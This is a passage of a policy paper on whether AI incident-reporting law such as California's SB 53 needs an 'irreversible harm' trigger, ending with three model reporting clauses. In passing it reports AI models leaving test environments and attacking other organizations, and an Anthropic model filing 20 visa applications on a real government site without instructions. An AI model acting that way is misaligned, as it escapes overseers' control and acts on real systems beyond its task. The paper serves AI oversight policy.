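The compensation argument supports rules that apply before harm occurs, but it supports an irreversibility trigger mainly when money can't replace what is lost, as with an extinct species. A dollar threshold doesn't help identify those losses. It is a sensible way to identify harms that would go uncompensated because the developer can't pay, since larger debts are more likely to go unpaid, but a threshold tied to what the developer could pay would be better.

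### Is everything irreversible?

A trigger that covered anything irreversible would cover every event, because time runs only one way and no one can truly undo anything. Sunstein's examples include a holiday in Greece and an afternoon of tennis, which uses up hours the player could have spent working. Every death is also permanent, as is the destruction of a refrigerator.

Sunstein first considers the modest reply that people who worry about irreversible harm are thinking only of large and lasting changes for the worse. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but does not call for a special principle to protect wisdom teeth. On this reading, irreversibility makes a harm more serious but has no separate role.

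He then distinguishes two further meanings. The economic one covers decisions that give up an option while information is still missing. The ethical one covers unique losses that neither money nor a substitute can replace. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, applies the same distinction to medicine and public health. The table shows how the distinction applies to five cases.

| Case | Can people reverse the decision when they learn of the harm? | Can money or a substitute replace the loss? |
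|---|---|---|
| A chatbot contributes to one death | Yes, the company can change or withdraw it | No |
| A company publishes the weights of a model that proves dangerous | No | Depends on the harm that follows |
| A company releases a microbe that wipes out a wild mussel | No | No |
| An AI system running a warehouse ruins $2 billion of insured stock | Yes, the owner can switch it off | Yes |
| A dentist removes a wisdom tooth | No | No, but few people would want one |

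The economic meaning of irreversibility answers much of the objection, because it concerns whether a decision can be undone rather than whether the harm can. The company whose chatbot a man talked to before he died can still change the chatbot, but nobody can recall published weights or a microbe that has spread through a river. A legislature could therefore regulate decisions that can't be undone more strictly, without claiming that the man's death was reversible.

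This works only if the harm develops slowly enough for people to learn and react. In the release example, all of the damage came in the second period. If a harmful model also did 60 of damage in the first period, releasing it in withdrawable form would be worth 18.5 − 9 = 9.5, only 1 more than the 8.5 from waiting. The Grok deepfakes are an example of such early harm, because switching off the feature would come too late for the people already pictured.

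The ethical meaning is less useful as a filter because every person is unique, so any product that causes a fatal accident would qualify. Sunstein says that unique goods aren't infinitely valuable and that people trade them against other goods all the time. Parents, for example, take some precautions to protect their children and decline others. He admits that the ethical meaning is hard to apply and doesn't suggest a specific rule.

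Both meanings cover the loss of a wisdom tooth, so a trigger would also need a minimum size of harm. Sunstein's distinction shows that "irreversible" can identify a limited group of decisions, but it can't be used to sort harms, because almost every serious harm to a person includes something that no one can restore.

American courts have given a workable meaning to "irreparable" harm, a concept similar to irreversible harm. A plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the defendant before trial, must show that irreparable harm is likely. Some appeals courts once presumed that environmental damage was irreparable. The Supreme Court rejected that presumption in 1987, but observed that money can seldom adequately compensate for an environmental injury.

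Irreparable harm doesn't guarantee an injunction, because judges also weigh the harm the order would do. For example, environmentalists once sought to close a logging road that foresters needed for removing diseased trees before the infection spread. Court practice is good evidence that the word "irreparable" can guide a decision. It is weaker evidence for a statutory trigger, because a judge hears both sides of one dispute, while a developer acting alone would have to apply the word in advance.

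### Do the casualty figures already cover it?

Death is irreversible, so a harm that kills more than 50 people needs no separate test of irreversibility. A skeptic of a separate trigger can therefore argue that the death toll is a good proxy for irreversibility and much easier to apply. SB 53 strengthens this argument because it covers foreseeable risks. If a permanent change, such as the escape of a model or the spread of a new virus, is likely to kill many people later, a developer may have to plan for it now.

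The evidence from real incidents gives the skeptic a little support, since irreversibility never decided any of Gomez and colleagues' ten cases by itself.

The proxy is too broad because the dollar threshold covers repairable damage, and too narrow because both thresholds miss permanent losses such as the extinction of the mussel or the destruction of the only copy of a country's historical archive.

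A death threshold also treats all harms above it alike. A city of 3 million would recover from an attack that killed 60 residents. If the victims were the last 60 fluent speakers of a language, the language would probably die with them, yet SB 53 would count the two attacks as equal. The difference between recoverable and permanent harm is greatest at the extreme. If a disaster killed 99 percent of humanity, the remaining 80 million or so people might rebuild, but nobody could rebuild if it killed everyone. A threshold of 50 deaths does not distinguish between these outcomes, and even a scale proportional to deaths would treat the second as only slightly worse.

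The most practical problem with counting injuries is that the count starts only when people are hurt, and the last chance to prevent the harm may come earlier, as it does when model weights are stolen. This matters more for incident reports than for safety frameworks, which deal with forecasts.

An irreversibility trigger can replace the numerical part of the definition, but it can't close gaps caused by the other parts, even if those gaps seem to come from the number. If legislators added "or irreversible" beside SB 53's figures and left its list of conduct unchanged, the law would still not cover the deepfakes.

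### The case for each position

The best argument for a separate trigger is that some decisions remove later choices before anyone is hurt, such as publishing a model's weights or releasing an organism that can reproduce in the wild. A threshold based on deaths would be met too late to affect these decisions, and those liable may never pay damages. The trigger could impose a mild requirement, such as a report or a trial on the company's own servers. As a precedent, the National Environmental Policy Act requires US agencies to discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" before they act, but does not forbid them to go ahead.

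Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, explained in 1989 why the timing of that duty matters. Officials are less willing to tear down a nearly finished project than to reconsider one they have just begun, so a late study may change nothing. A company that has sold a model to ten million customers is in a similar position. This argument for a separate trigger is much weaker if the trigger leads to a ban, because a ban also causes permanent losses.

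Those who would make irreversibility a factor within severity can cite Pindyck's figures, in which a longer-lasting pollutant changes the decision even though it never becomes permanent. A test that only separates reversible from irreversible harm would miss such differences. A regulator who treats permanence as a matter of degree can ignore the wisdom tooth, give great weight to the mussel and weigh both against the drawbacks of delay, much as judges do when considering injunctions. The FRONTIER bill already includes the magnitude of a risk as a factor for assessors to consider, so Congress could add duration and difficulty of repair in a single sentence.

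A factor can easily drop out in practice, however, as irreversibility does in the EU code when companies decide whether a risk is acceptable. To have any effect, it would have to be part of that decision, and someone would have to explain how much it counted. A factor would also not help with an event such as the theft of model weights, where a prompt report matters more than a better estimate of severity.

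The case for using only numerical thresholds is that they cover most of the worst outcomes and leave officials little room to bend the rule. Sunstein notes that flexibility isn't always desirable, and a legislature may want to bind future officials who will face lobbying or be tempted by short-term gains. A fixed number does this better than a word like "irreversible", whose meaning officials can argue about. It also avoids the risk that a regulator will see the permanent harm in releasing a model and overlook the permanent harm in delaying it.

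Supporters of this position can deal with the clearest gap by naming the event in the law, as the FRONTIER bill does with the theft of model weights. Nobody would then have to decide what "irreversible" means. Stolen weights are easy to list because developers have worried about them for years, but a list leaves out any permanent harm that legislators don't think of in advance.

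## Drafting an irreversibility trigger

The right condition for an irreversibility trigger depends on what the trigger requires. A ban needs a narrow and certain condition, while a two-page report can be required under a looser one. Most disputes would begin over the meaning of "irreversible".

### What counts as undone

Whether people have undone a harm depends on the state they are trying to restore. Suppose a malfunction corrupts 400,000 patient records, 3 percent of which already contained errors. If technicians restore the records from a backup with the same errors, they have undone the harm, although 3 percent of them still contain errors.

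The baseline is harder to choose when things were already changing. If a rival company would have published an equally capable model in ten months anyway, a theft of model weights makes a difference for only ten months, although the developer's loss of control is permanent compared with the day before the theft. Comparing with what would have happened without the theft measures the damage better, but it requires a forecast that few companies could make in the three days they have to report, so the day before is the more practical baseline for a reporting duty.

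*Beyond Remediation* (Duseja, 2026) offers a definition written for AI, in which "effectively irreversible harm" is harm "for which restoration to functional equivalence is not feasible within governance-relevant time horizons". A replacement is functionally equivalent if it works as well as the original, even if it isn't identical. This standard is sensible for servers and substations but works badly for things that people value because they are originals. If a museum replaced a burned Vermeer with a copy that no visitor could tell from the original, few people would say that it had undone the loss.

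The phrase "governance-relevant time horizons" could mean the length of a lawsuit, a governor's term or a generation, so a statute would need to specify a number. A one-year limit would allow enough time to rebuild most computer systems, but it is too long for an emergency phone line. If engineers took five months to repair the line, the outage would count as reversible, and only the deaths of people who couldn't get through would meet the trigger. A drafter could set a limit of seven days for services that keep people alive. The trigger should then say "irreversible or long-lasting", as the EU's Environmental Crime Directive does, because an eight-day outage would exceed the limit without being permanent.

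Drafters do best to address the cost of repair and responsibility for it together. Suppose a faulty model wipes the only digital archive of a small town's library. Specialists could rebuild it from scattered paper records for $2 million, but the library's yearly budget is $300,000 and no court has ordered the developer to pay. The townspeople will probably never see the archive again, although the developer would call the loss reversible because somebody could repair it. A definition that counts only the money and skills actually available for repair would treat the loss as irreversible unless the developer agreed to pay.

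The drafter also has to say what must be restored. Gomez and colleagues describe four layers, and a developer can check the first three, which cover containment, control and the technical systems. A trigger that also required the recovery of public trust would leave developers unsure when it applied.

### Duseja's four tracks

Duseja's main contribution is to attach different consequences to different kinds of harm. The examples in the table are illustrations.

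| Harm | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A product does harm that people can repair | Ordinary remedies | A billing assistant overcharges 2,000 customers, who get refunds |
| A product does irreversible harm to a few people | Strict liability | A chatbot invents a criminal record for a teacher, whose career never recovers |
| A product does irreversible harm across a whole system | Precautions built into the technology | Fabricated news spreads until voters stop believing genuine reports |
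| A product works as intended and replaces workers | Economic policy to help people and regions adjust | Insurers replace most of their claims clerks |

The precautions for system-wide harm are traceable human oversight, limits on how uncertain a model may be when it makes particular decisions, deliberate friction in the user interface, and technical records of where content came from.

Separating the tracks is a good idea because different permanent harms need different treatment. Banning every model that could ruin one person's reputation would be absurd, and awarding damages to one voter would not help the electorate as a whole. The last track also keeps job losses out of product safety law, where a regulator would have no defect to correct.

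The proposal fits some harms much better than others. Duseja reserves the system-wide track for harm that people cannot undo, that changes trust or credibility across many settings, and that spreads faster than anyone can correct it. A theft of model weights meets the first condition and perhaps the last, but it doesn't change whom people trust, and neither does the extinction of a river mussel. Both would probably fall into the strict liability track, where nobody has to act until the damage is done and somebody sues.

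No government has tried the scheme, so there is no evidence that officials would sort cases consistently. A legislature could test this cheaply by giving two groups of assessors the same 40 incidents and comparing their answers. If the groups disagreed about 15 of the 40, developers would disagree at least as often, since they would have money at stake.

### How serious the harm must be

Without a minimum size of harm, the trigger would cover pulling a wisdom tooth or felling a tree. The minimum could be a number, such as 100 people, or a description, such as the loss of a species or of a unique public record. A number works for harm to people, but the extinction of a mussel species needs a description because it may not injure anyone.

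Choosing between "serious or irreversible" and "serious and irreversible" is easier once the law sets a time limit for recovery. In environmental law, "serious and irreversible" can exclude a river that takes 60 years to recover, because the river does eventually recover. Under a one-year limit, that damage counts as irreversible, so "and" no longer excludes the river. The "and" test still excludes trivial permanent losses, as the drafter wants.

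The new trigger should be joined to SB 53's numerical thresholds with "or", since "and" would narrow the law. The loss of a country's only seismic archive would then count because it is serious and permanent, even if it fell below those thresholds.

### How probable, and who must show it

The probability of harm that a trigger should require depends on what the duty costs. Suppose a report takes $20,000 of staff time and has a one in ten chance of letting somebody prevent a $200 million loss. The report is worth making if the loss is more than 0.1 percent likely, because 0.1 percent of a tenth of $200 million is $20,000. Suppose instead that the law delays a release for three months, which costs users $150 million but is certain to prevent the same loss. The delay is worthwhile only if the loss is more than 75 percent likely. If the loss would be $10 billion, that figure falls to 1.5 percent.

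These sums leave out anything that money can't replace, so a legislature couldn't copy the percentages into a statute. The order they suggest is still useful. "Substantial risk" or even "reason to suspect" is enough for a report, while a ban on a useful product should require harm that is "likely" or extremely large.

A statute also has to say who must prove the risk. The developer has most of the evidence but also a reason not to look for more. According to LawAI, a developer can limit what California's Office of Emergency Services learns by assessing the risks of internal use less thoroughly, because SB 53 requires summaries only of the assessments the developer chooses to conduct. A trigger that depends on what the developer knows would similarly reward developers for investigating less.

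One answer is to require developers to keep adequate systems for detecting incidents, and to report an incident once they have good reason to believe that one has occurred. For a review before release, the state could follow the Telstra judgment in New South Wales. A regulator would first have to show a plausible threat of irreversible harm, and the developer would then have to show that the threat was negligible. A ban may stop a harmless activity, so the state should usually have to prove the danger itself, unless the company is applying for a license that the law requires.

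### Report, review or ban

Requiring a report is the least burdensome consequence, and it produces information that later decisions need. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may lock in bad policy and acting late may leave society exposed. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather the evidence, which fits the economists' argument about option value.

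SB 53 requires a developer to report only the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain" description. A report under an irreversibility trigger should also say whether anyone can still stop or undo the harm, and what they would need to do so. If thieves have copied a model's weights, other developers might want to check for the same intruders immediately. But LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't authorize the state to share incident reports with other developers exposed to the same failure.

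An outside review can help before a company makes a decision, such as whether to publish a model's weights, but it can't help after a theft. California will soon have organizations that could do these reviews. SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, sets up a system for certifying independent verification organizations, and the state must publish the application requirements and criteria by May 1, 2027. A three-week review before publication would burden the company less than a ban and would happen while it could still decide not to publish.

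A ban prevents the most harm if the prediction is right but wastes the most if it is wrong. A temporary shutdown order is stricter than a review but less strict than a ban, and officials can reverse it. If a regulator switches off a model for four days and finds no danger, most users lose little. The regulator would still have to consider users who can't wait, such as a hospital that uses the model to check drug doses.

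### Fair notice

Under the Due Process Clause, American courts can refuse to enforce a law as too vague if it fails to give people fair notice of what it requires or to give officials enough guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement. In *Connally v. General Construction* (1926), the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that punished state contractors for paying less than the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". Employers paid many different rates, and nobody could say where a locality ended. A criminal ban on releasing models that threaten "irreversible harm" would invite the same objection.

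Courts tolerate vaguer wording when the penalty is civil. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a village's licensing rule for shops that sold items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It reasoned that businesses can study a regulation in advance and ask officials what it means, and that civil penalties do less damage than criminal ones. It added that a law is less open to a vagueness challenge if it punishes only people who knew what they were doing.

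Civil penalties still require notice. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Court set aside indecency findings against two television networks, including a fine of about $1.24 million against ABC and its affiliates, because the FCC had tightened its policy after the broadcasts.

A vague trigger is easier to defend for a reporting duty than for a ban. A developer unsure whether it must report can file a report anyway, which takes some staff time but doesn't stop it from doing anything else it wants to do. In California, an unnecessary report also does little damage to a company's reputation, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. Under a ban, that developer would have to either cancel a release that may be lawful or risk the penalty.

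The difference is one of degree, since SB 53 also lets the state fine a large developer for failing to report. If California fined a company that failed to report a permanent loss of private test data because it hadn't realized the loss was "irreversible harm", the company could reasonably complain that it lacked fair notice. A drafter could prevent most such cases by limiting fines to developers that knew an event qualified or ignored a written request from the state. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from September 2026, goes further and recommends trying out safe harbors to protect companies that report early and candidly.

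### A standard or a list

A general standard, such as "serious and irreversible harm", covers events that legislators haven't thought of, but each developer has to interpret it. A list of specific events takes longer to write but is quicker to apply. For example, an engineer can usually tell within hours that someone has copied a file, but engineers, lawyers and biologists might argue for a month about whether the copying threatens permanent harm.

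The California legislature's findings in SB 53 call for "standardized, and objective reporting", but the statute doesn't fully follow them. Its item on deceptive models requires a developer to judge whether a model's deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and LawAI objects that a developer can't judge this with confidence.

A precise list can also set the wrong conditions. For example, SB 53 lists the theft of model weights but covers it only if it causes an injury.

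### California's order for a new definition

Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) on September 18, 2026. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order followed several incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models left their test environments and attacked other organizations. According to GovAI, California officials had said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

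The order gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The order called for a new definition of critical safety incidents that would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and cover those that large developers had recently reported. It also addressed outside audits, independent checks of safety frameworks and a "kill switch" for frontier models. The order didn't mention irreversibility, and it couldn't amend SB 53 by itself.

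A definition drafted to cover recent incidents gives less protection against an event that doesn't resemble any of them, which is the usual weakness of a list.

LawAI responded with *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*. It would make four kinds of event reportable when they occur, "whether or not harm results":

- unauthorized access to unreleased model weights, or their alteration or removal
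- a model's circumvention of its developer's controls
- an autonomous cyberattack by a model
- damage to critical infrastructure or disruption of it

Developers would also have to report any death, serious injury or substantial property damage that a model materially contributed to, if the harm arose from a listed danger such as a CBRN weapon or from automated AI research.

None of the four events depends on the word "irreversible", though the first covers a loss that nobody can undo. The restriction to unreleased weights is sensible, because downloading weights the company has already published does no further damage. The item on infrastructure is broader than the EU's trigger and would cover a 30-hour blackout that left no lasting damage.

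The proposal includes three remedies for events that the list misses. The Office of Emergency Services could add categories by regulation, without a new statute. Developers would have to report near misses and any other incident they consider important to public safety, public health or national security. The reporting duty would cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, not just those above 10^26 computing operations. LawAI points out that public data don't show whether the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was above that line.

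The catch-all avoids much of the fair notice problem, since a company knows its own opinion. But a company can easily evade it by deciding that an embarrassing incident doesn't matter. Regulation by the agency is the stronger remedy, although it gives officials some of the discretion that a fixed list removes.

The recommendations California published on November 18 would expand incident reporting, have the state set mandatory safety standards for all AI companies, require independent testing and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). On December 1, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and that he planned another order the following week to help agencies prepare (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed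 up new AI*, 2026). Whether the bills become law will depend on the legislature, which convenes on December 7, and on Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who has promised "full incident reporting". As of December 5, SB 53's definition is unchanged.

The federal government is working on its own process for disclosing incidents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers in October to disclose incidents immediately, and that it had put Emil Michael, a defense official, in charge of designing the process.

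### Three model clauses

When triggered, the three clauses below each require a confidential report to the state within 72 hours. They apply to all of a frontier developer's foundation models. The first two use this definition: "Harm is irreversible if the money and skills actually available for repair could not restore the earlier state, or one that works equally well, within one year."

**Clause 1, a general standard**

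> A developer shall report any event involving one of its models that causes irreversible harm or a substantial risk of it.

**Clause 2, a standard with a minimum of seriousness**

> A developer shall report any event involving one of its models that causes serious and irreversible harm or a substantial risk of it. Harm is serious if it gravely affects at least 100 people, counting together all harm from the same cause in any 12 months, or if it destroys a species, a public archive or another irreplaceable thing of public importance.

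**Clause 3, a list of events**

> A developer shall report each of these events, whether or not harm results:
> (a) someone gains unauthorized access to the unreleased weights of one of its models, or copies or alters them without permission;
> (b) one of its models gets around the developer's controls;
> (c) one of its models carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight;
> (d) one of its models gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

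The first three items of the list follow LawAI's proposal, and the fourth adapts SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

Whether a result is wrong depends on which events the state should hear about. The table is based on the assumption that it should hear about lasting harm to many people and any sign that a model or its weights have escaped control. Two of the six events don't meet that standard. People directed the Binance theft, so a police report is more suitable. After the single death linked to a chatbot, the family can sue and the company can still change its product. A legislature that wanted to hear about every death, as the EU does, would judge the result for that event differently.

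| Event | Should the state get a report? | Clause 1, standard | Clause 2, with a minimum | Clause 3, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Yes | Unclear | Probably wrongly missed | Covered |
| Stolen weights, no injury so far | Yes | Covered | Unclear | Covered |
| Binance theft | No | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| One death linked to a chatbot | No | Wrongly caught | Left out | Left out |
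| Sexual deepfakes in large numbers | Yes | Covered | Covered | Wrongly missed |
| Engineered pathogen | Yes | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The results for Binance under the first two clauses depend on the exchange being able to repay its customers. If it couldn't, their loss would be irreversible and both clauses might cover it, provided the hijacked tool ran on a frontier developer's model.

Clause 1 covers far too much outside the six events. If a model has 200 million users and one in 10,000 suffers some small permanent harm each year, such as losing an old apple tree after bad pruning advice, the developer would have to file 20,000 reports a year with the state, or about 55 a day. An official looking for a report of a stolen model would have to search through all of them.

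Clause 2 removes those reports but brings back the need to forecast. After a theft of weights, the developer has to decide whether there is a substantial risk that somebody will use the copy to gravely harm 100 people. Its lawyers could argue that the thieves only want a cheap chatbot. The damage at Hugging Face was mostly repairable, so OpenAI could have argued that the clause didn't apply. But the rule for adding up harm covers the deepfakes, and would also cover the chatbot if similar deaths reached 100 in a year.

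Clause 3 covers the stolen weights and the break-in without requiring a forecast. It misses the deepfakes because they aren't on its list. xAI's model did roughly what its users asked, so it didn't get around its developer's controls. Legislators could add sexual images of real people as a fifth item, but only because they now know about the problem.

It is also unclear whether the list covers some cases. Hoefer describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them. Item (b) would cover the episode if Anthropic had blocked the live site and the model found a way past the block. But if Anthropic had left the site open, the model had no control to get around,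 and the list would miss it even though it was acting on a real government system without instructions.

Item (b) would also catch many trivial events. Suppose a developer runs 1 million tests a day, and in one of every 50,000 a model opens a file it was supposed to leave alone. That would produce 20 reports a day, almost all of them unimportant. The developer could report such cases together once a month, as long as they stayed inside the test environment and affected nobody else.

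Clauses 2 and 3 together would give the intended answer for all six events, since each covers cases the other misses. This is weak evidence in their favor, because a clause is easy to fit to events already known. A fairer test would be to settle the wording now and apply it to incidents over the next 12 months.
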